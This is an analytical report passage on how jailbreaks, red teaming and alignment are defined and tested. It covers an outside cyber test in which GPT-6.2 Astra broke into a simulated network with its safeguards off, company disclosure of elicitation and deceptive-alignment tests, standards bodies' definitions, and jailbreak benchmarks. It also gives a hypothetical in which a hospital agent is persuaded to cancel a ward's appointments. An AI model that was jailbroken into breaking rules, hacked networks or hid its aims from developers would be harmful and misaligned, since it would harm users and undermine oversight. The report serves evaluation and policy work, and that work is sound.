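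The two-sentence summary of the full report, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Nobody jailbroke the models, because there were no cyber safeguards to get past. The result shows what an attacker could do with one of these models after getting past its safeguards, or after stealing a copy without them, but not how hard the safeguards would be to get past. OpenAI's refusal rate is some evidence of that difficulty, but it doesn't measure what happens after an attack succeeds.

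The result isn't evidence of misalignment either. The testers asked the models to break into a network, and the models did. An aligned model in Christiano's sense, one that tries to do what its operator wants, could have done the same. "Red teaming" is also an awkward label, because the models acted as the red team, and the testers wanted to know how well they did it.

The network also had no security staff watching it, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. A well-defended company might have detected the attack. But unlike in earlier networks, the testers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. That makes the result stronger evidence about real networks than the institute's test in April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly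 defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The conditions also make it possible to check a company's claim. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 reserves "Critical" for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The institute, an outside body, ran its own test and concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold. The test used one simulated network rather than many real systems, so the results don't prove OpenAI's claim.

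A second outside evaluator measured a smaller jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard challenges on real software and hardware rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. In the British test, GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Both evaluators found a large improvement, and the difference in its size probably comes from the tasks, because a model that has just become good enough for one network may go from always failing to always succeeding.

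### What companies disclose

A test of what a model can do also depends on elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full abilities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, compared what eight companies had disclosed about elicitation for their 2025 models. Its standard was the EU Code of Practice's requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation.

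| Company and model | Number of attempts | Other methods disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Five, in a virology test | Tools, improved prompts, and versions trained to be helpful without refusing |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12, in hacking challenges | Tools, extra training and improved prompts, without saying which tests used the last two |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 in hacking tests; 50 in tests for deceptive alignment | Tools, improved prompts and software that helps the model plan |
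| Meta (Llama 4), xAI (Grok-4), DeepSeek (R1), Z.ai (GLM-4.6), Alibaba Cloud (Qwen3-Max) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Deceptive alignment means that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Google DeepMind disclosed that its test for this involved 50 attempts, so readers can tell that the test had many chances to catch it. The company also disclosed that its tests of AI research skills gave the model either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, so readers can see that the total time was about 32 hours either way.

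Even with these details, the companies' scores aren't comparable, because a score from a hacking test that allows 12 attempts isn't equivalent to one from a test that allows 50. But a reader who knows these limits can see the mismatch, and might ask OpenAI for its results after one attempt. For the other five companies, a reader couldn't tell whether the scores were mismatched.

A company may have done work that is listed here as "not mentioned". It's also a little unfair to judge Llama 4 and R1 by the Code of Practice, because they came out before it existed. Disclosure doesn't prove that a test was good, and readers can't confirm from OpenAI's system card that its testers made the 12 attempts it reports.

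### Words, disclosure or access?

Outsiders may be unable to check a safety claim because its words are unclear, the company hasn't disclosed what it did, or they lack the access needed to test the claim themselves. One way to tell which obstacle matters most is to ask what would have solved the problem in each case.

Unclear terms did damage in the Fable 5 dispute, which cut off customers for more than two weeks. But the government could not have used an agreed definition of "jailbreak" to determine whether the Amazon finding was dangerous. Testing other models on the same tasks provided much better evidence. Anthropic also complained that the government's letter did not detail the concern behind it, an unusual case of a company asking for disclosure.

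Missing details matter more than definitions when comparing Fable 5.1 and Astra. Readers could work out most of what each claim means if both companies published the requests, the attempts, the safeguards and the judge's rule, even if each kept its own definitions. Readers would still need those details if both companies adopted NIST's definition of a jailbreak.

Even when a company discloses everything, readers must rely on its honesty and competence unless outsiders have the access to check its claims. The British institute needed OpenAI's cooperation to test a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off before its release. Anthropic and OpenAI needed each other's cooperation too. Testing jailbreaks on a public product requires less cooperation. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study dated 16 June, tested Fable 5 and Claude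 Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests, and used three other models to recheck which attacks had succeeded. But an outsider with only the public product often can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped an attack, and can lose access without warning, as Fable 5's users did that month.

Anthropic has promised the US government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, and the auditors promised under the White House Accord may also get access. A hospital is unlikely to get either kind of access, so it depends on what companies and testers publish.

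On this evidence, missing disclosure is the biggest obstacle to comparing companies' claims, and lack of access is the biggest obstacle to confirming them. Unclear words come third, because the choice of word matters much less when a company describes exactly what it did. Disclosure probably matters most overall, since even testers with excellent access can't help the public unless they publish their test conditions. If the British institute had announced only that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a company network 12 times out of 12, many readers would have concluded that anyone with a ChatGPT account could do the same. However, this evidence comes from a few prominent cases involving the companies that disclose the most. For the five that disclosed nothing about elicitation, outsiders can't yet tell what the next obstacle would be.

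## What have efforts to agree on common definitions achieved?

Some organisations have tried to agree on what the words mean, while others have instead tried to get everyone to run the same test. By early December 2026, neither approach had produced a definition of "jailbreak", "red teaming" or "alignment" that AI companies in general must use. The shared tests have achieved more than the attempts to agree on definitions, though mostly for narrow questions.

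### Definitions from NIST and from the companies

On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft successor to its catalogue of attacks. The draft, by Vassilev and colleagues, keeps the title *Adversarial Machine Learning* but has a new number, SP 2400-102, and is open for public comment until 18 December. A draft doesn't replace a final edition, so if the hospital signed a contract in December 2026 that required red teaming "as NIST defines it", the safest wording would cite the 2025 edition, AI 100-2, by number and year.

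The draft focuses on attacks on agents and ways to limit the damage. According to NIST (2026), it has a new index of these attacks, alongside the general index, so that other documents can refer to a particular attack precisely. This will help only if the labels in the index match the definitions better than they did in the 2025 edition.

The existing definition of a jailbreak, which concerns restrictions on a model's "outputs", is also somewhat harder to apply to agents than to chatbots. With a chatbot, the harm is in what it writes. But suppose the hospital gives an agent access to its booking system, and a user persuades it to break a rule and cancel every appointment on a ward. The agent's written reply might be a polite confirmation. A safeguard failed, but under the 2025 wording this was a jailbreak only if the command the agent sent to the booking software counts as an output.

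In January, well before the draft, NIST (2026) published a request for information that invited public comment on how to secure agents and cited the 2025 catalogue as a resource. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) count more than 80 substantive comments in response.

Xander Davies, one of the draft's five authors, works for Britain's AI Security Institute. He also worked on the 2025 edition, so British involvement isn't new. That involvement makes testers in the two governments more likely to understand each other, but it doesn't commit Britain to using the definitions, which don't bind American companies either. NIST (2025) described the previous edition's guidelines as voluntary. The new draft is meant to inform other standards by "establishing a common language", so its influence depends on whether others copy from it.

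The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published its own definition of red teaming in 2023. It describes red teaming as a structured process of probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. This is nearly as broad as the US government's definitions, but the failure has to be harmful. It probably excludes the engineer who checks a chatbot's answers to 500 sums, but it covers the nurses and patients who spent two weekends looking for frightening or insulting answers.

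Forum members don't have to use the term this way. The definition can cover both of Anthropic's senses of "red teaming", attacks on safeguards and attacks on networks. That breadth is convenient for members, but it does little to help readers tell which kind of attack took place.

### International standards

ISO and IEC published a general vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022. It defines basic terms such as "AI system", and later standards build on it. It came out two months before anyone had coined "prompt injection" and four months before ChatGPT, so it was too early to settle arguments about attacks on chatbots.

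A newer series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, includes a project devoted to red teaming. The scope of that project, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, includes definitions of red-teaming terms, methods for planning and carrying out an exercise, and procedures for documenting and reporting findings. It is meant to apply to all types of AI system. If the committee delivers all of this, it will have attached a procedure to the term, which the US government's definitions didn't attempt.

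The procedure will follow ISO's existing standards for software testing where they fit. That should please buyers, because software testers are used to recording their plans, tests and results, and the hospital could ask a supplier for those documents. The planned scope also includes advice on red teaming throughout a system's life cycle, which might partly satisfy Majumdar and colleagues, who want the questioning to start before anyone builds the system.

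Progress has been slow, however, and many of the models that companies were red-teaming when the project began are now obsolete. ISO and IEC registered the project at stage 20 on 15 April 2025; publication is stage 60. DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as an approved work item in late August 2026, in its entry titled *Artificial intelligence*.

A companion project, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, covers only systems that take a written prompt and return text. It is meant to set requirements for assessing their quality, including safety, with red teaming as one of the methods. A working group has prepared a draft, which builds on Part 7, also unfinished. The scope is also a problem for the hospital, because a chatbot that analyzes photographs of rashes would fall at least partly outside it.

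Singapore proposed Part 8, and in April 2026 it hosted the committee's plenary meeting, which was to bring together more than 35 national bodies. One aim is to make test results more consistent and comparable, according to Indiplomacy (2026). Lack of comparability is the most obvious weakness of published jailbreak rates. But coverage of the announcement shows how hard it is to control the way a term is used. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems* explained red teaming as ethical hackers simulating cyberattacks, whereas the standard treats it as a way to assess quality and safety.

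Other parts of the series have progressed further. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (November 2025) applies the general software-testing standards to AI. A third part was in final draft in 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) covers verification and validation, including mathematical proof and simulation. Engineers had settled most of that vocabulary long before they tested chatbots, which may be why these parts progressed faster.

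ISO plans to publish Parts 7 and 8 as technical specifications, the format it uses when a subject is still developing or when it doesn't yet expect enough agreement for a full international standard. Part 7 would therefore be somewhat provisional even when finished. Companies could also ignore it unless a contract or law referred to it.

### European standards

In Europe a standard can have more legal weight. In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for the AI Act. A system that meets these standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. The work was due in 2025 but ran late, which was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to delay the rules on high-risk systems.

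The Commission's original request covered those high-risk systems, but not the duty in Article 55 to carry out adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models. The standards with the strongest legal effect were therefore not going to explain the one place where the Act mentions red teaming. For high-risk systems, the Act uses different terms. Article 15 lists attacks that a cybersecurity standard has to address, such as data poisoning and "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to make a model err. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as such an input, because a jailbroken model is often doing exactly what the user asked.

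ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, has finished its AI security standard, EN 304 223. It is based on a voluntary code of practice that the British government published in January 2025. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that spring and then into a European standard, which national standards bodies have to adopt as their own. Companies don't have to follow the standard, and following it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because the Commission addressed its request for standards to CEN and CENELEC.

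For those who follow it, the standard requires developers to test an AI system's security before release and its operator to test it again before putting it to use. HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* explains that these tests cover behaviour under "adversarial or unexpected conditions", including misuse, manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information. That wording covers both senses of "adversarial" that Singh and colleagues distinguished. The standard encourages the use of independent testers but does not require them. HackerOne sells red teaming, so it has a commercial reason to stress independent testing.

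Of these efforts, only this standard would require the hospital itself to act. As the operator, the hospital would have to test the chatbot before patients used it, however much testing the supplier had done. The standard doesn't specify a test method, a number of attempts or a maximum success rate, so two hospitals could both comply and learn very different things.

### Agreeing on a test

People can sometimes agree on a test without agreeing on a definition. If everyone sends the same requests to their models and uses the same judge to score the responses, "resistant to jailbreaks" means whatever that test measures, and the scores at least measure the same thing.

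MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, took this approach with AILuminate, its family of safety benchmarks. In October 2025 it released version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark. The test measures how often a model answers hazardous requests safely, both when they are written plainly and when the same kinds of request are wrapped in common jailbreaks. The difference is the "resilience gap". With jailbreaks, the share of safe answers fell by an average of about 20 percentage points across 39 text models, and by about 25 across five models that also accept images.

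Like Wei and colleagues' experiments, the benchmark includes plain requests as a control. But the gap on its own can still mislead. Take two models:

| | Safe answers to plain requests | Safe answers under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 75% | 20 points |
| Model B | 50% | 45% | 5 points |

Model B has the smaller gap but is far more dangerous. Attackers gain little from jailbreaking it because they seldom need to. A buyer therefore also needs to see at least one of the other two columns. A supplier who advertised only a "record low resilience gap" would be making an unclear claim, even though the test is shared.

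Developers can also train their models on a public test. NIST's evaluation platform may avoid this problem. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July that the AI Technology Evaluation would grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. Developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen. But outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes either, so the public has to trust NIST to do it. Chouldechova and colleagues had to read the requests in a jailbreak test to discover that some broke no rule.

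Governments have also run tests together. The AI institutes of several countries formed a network in November 2024. Singapore's institute led one of the network's joint exercises in 2025, with participants from Japan, Britain, the EU, Kenya and elsewhere. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The tests covered five categories: resistance to jailbreaks, privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. Both people and an AI model judged the answers.

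The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the AI judge. The judge's reliability matters more for a common test, because a judge that makes more mistakes in one language can make the safeguards look weaker in that language when they aren't. To make scores comparable, testers therefore have to check the judge in each language as well as translate the prompts and keep everything else the same.

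The network's next exercise tested agents, looking at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in how the models scored. That was probably the right priority, because an agent's results also depend on the tools it has and how many steps it may take. But an exercise like this produces advice for testers, which the hospital can't use to choose a supplier.

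On 14 October 2026, Singapore announced a guide to testing AI agents and a scheme to accredit AI testing firms, as reported in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Accreditation could show the hospital that a testing firm is competent, but it would not by itself make two suppliers' results comparable, because two competent firms might run different tests.

### Two American moves in September 2026

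On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) points out in *What's In A Name?* that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. The new term therefore covers the same systems as the old one, including very simple ones.

Agencies complied quickly. NIST's long-standing topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). NIST last changed the page on 30 September, the day after the order, and it still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under that name. In January NIST had asked about "AI agent systems". By October, guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA referred to "SI agents", and the NIST and NSA centres responsible for it had "Super Intelligence" in their names. Their definition of an SI agent requires a system to act autonomously in pursuit of a specified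 goal, but not to be more intelligent than a person.

Hardly anyone outside the government has adopted its terminology. Townsend (2026) wrote "AI agents" throughout the headline and summary of an article on the same guidance, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. Townsend also called the agents "rogue", which suggests bad intentions, whereas the agencies' term, "SI control incident", also covers well-meaning agents.

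For most purposes, a reader can just replace "SI" with "AI". But the US government's new vocabulary makes one of the clearer distinctions in the debate about alignment harder to express. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and some of them insist that aligning such a system is a different problem from aligning a product. A federal report on "super intelligence alignment" might now describe work on keeping control of a system that can outwit its makers, or work on stopping a medicines chatbot from inventing doses.

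The second move had more substance. On the same day, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

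An auditor could help the hospital considerably without defining any terms. If a company reports that outside experts attacked its model for two months, an auditor with access to the records can check whether they did. But the deadlines are set so that a company could hire its auditor a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against, and until then the auditor may have to work from the company's own policies. A company that promised little would easily pass such an audit. It also matters whether the auditors publish anything, since a private report to the company or the government would not help the hospital.

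Few of these efforts place a duty on anyone.

| Effort | Position in early December 2026 | Who has to follow it | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 2400-102 | Draft, open for comment | Nobody | Words |
| Frontier Model Forum definition | Published in 2023 | Nobody | A word |
| ISO/IEC 42119, Parts 7 and 8 | In preparation | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to them | Words and procedures |
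| CEN and CENELEC standards for the AI Act | Late | Nobody, but following them brings a legal advantage | Requirements for high-risk systems |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it | That testing must happen, but not how |
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark | Version 0.5 published in 2025 | Nobody | A test |
| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Announced in July 2026 | Nobody | A test |
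| Joint government exercises | Several completed | The institutes that take part | A test, for that exercise |
| White House Accord | First deadline on 31 December | Six companies, by their own promise | Audits and internal controls |

The EU's Code of Practice is stricter than most of these efforts, because a provider that signs but then ignores it loses its simplest way of showing that it obeys the law.

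### The case against a common vocabulary

CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Singapore has taken the idea of common terms to the United Nations, where its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, argued in September 2026 that countries need common rules and testing standards, and perhaps a new international institution. There are reasonable grounds for caution about common definitions, even though they seem hard to object to.

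The most common worry is that an early standard would make a weak method hard to replace. If a committee had decided in 2023 how to count jailbreaks, it might well have chosen to search answers for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", because many researchers were doing that. Souly and colleagues later found that this method badly overrates attacks. By then the method would have been in contracts, and perhaps in law, and companies that had passed the test would have had a reason to defend it.

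I don't think this is as strong an argument against standards as it looks, because methods also freeze without them.

Ran and colleagues found researchers reusing a crude list of refusal phrases. The list had become a standard by habit and no committee was responsible for revising it, whereas a formal standard at least has an owner and a date.

A related objection is that AI security changes too quickly to standardise. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that extends the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI (NIST, 2026). NIST presented it as support for monitoring and updating AI systems continuously. The need for continuous updates is a good reason to distrust a certificate that never expires, but a much weaker reason to avoid a common definition. Flu vaccines need regular updates because the virus changes, but doctors can still define a flu case the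 same way each winter, and they need to do so to know whether the vaccine worked.

The objection that different purposes need different definitions is harder to answer. The hospital has little use for a jailbreak count that includes retraining the model, but a government deciding whether the model's weights should become public needs one. With a single definition, one of them would get the wrong number. More specific terms, such as "prompt jailbreak" for the hospital's concern, would help if someone defined them too. "Intent alignment" was meant to be more specific than "alignment", but Christiano and Krueger still define it differently.

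Disagreements about alignment are often about whose interests a system should serve, rather than about wording. A committee could settle whether a failed attempt counts as a jailbreak, and most people would accept the answer because it affects little beyond record-keeping. It could not settle in the same way whether a hospital's chatbot should serve the managers or the patients, and a standard that called one of those "alignment" would only hide the choice. None of the projects described here focuses mainly on alignment, which is probably sensible.

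### Translating instead of merging

A more modest plan is to let each organisation keep its vocabulary and publish a guide to how the terms correspond. In 2023 Singapore and NIST published such a mapping, often called a crosswalk, between Singapore's AI testing framework and NIST's risk framework. OWASP, which has a red-teaming manual, has also mapped its list of risks to the NIST and MITRE catalogues.

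A mapping is useful only if it describes the relationship between two terms accurately. Treating NIST's "jailbreak" and MITRE's as the same would be wrong, since only NIST's definition includes failed prompts and only MITRE's includes retraining. Marking the two terms as overlapping, and listing what each leaves out, would prevent most of the confusion.

Even an accurate mapping between definitions can't convert one published total into another. Suppose a tester succeeds in 40 of 1,000 attempts to get round a model's restrictions with prompts, and in 8 of 10 attempts to retrain a downloaded copy.

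| Definition | What counts | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 | Every attempt by prompt | 1,000 |
| MITRE | Successes by any method | 48 |
| OWASP, 2025 | Successes by prompt | 40 at most |

Anyone with the tester's log can quickly work out all three figures, but the figure of 48 alone isn't enough to work out the other two, because it doesn't show how many attempts failed or how many successes came from retraining. The translation therefore requires a log that includes the method and outcome of every attempt.

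Agreeing on what goes into that log looks easier than agreeing on what a jailbreak is. NIST, MITRE and OWASP could each keep their own definition, and if one of them changed it, testers could recount the old records instead of repeating the tests. The scope of the planned ISO standard on red teaming already includes reporting procedures, so a list of what to log would fit there. The hospital could also put the list in its tender now and ask both suppliers to fill it in.
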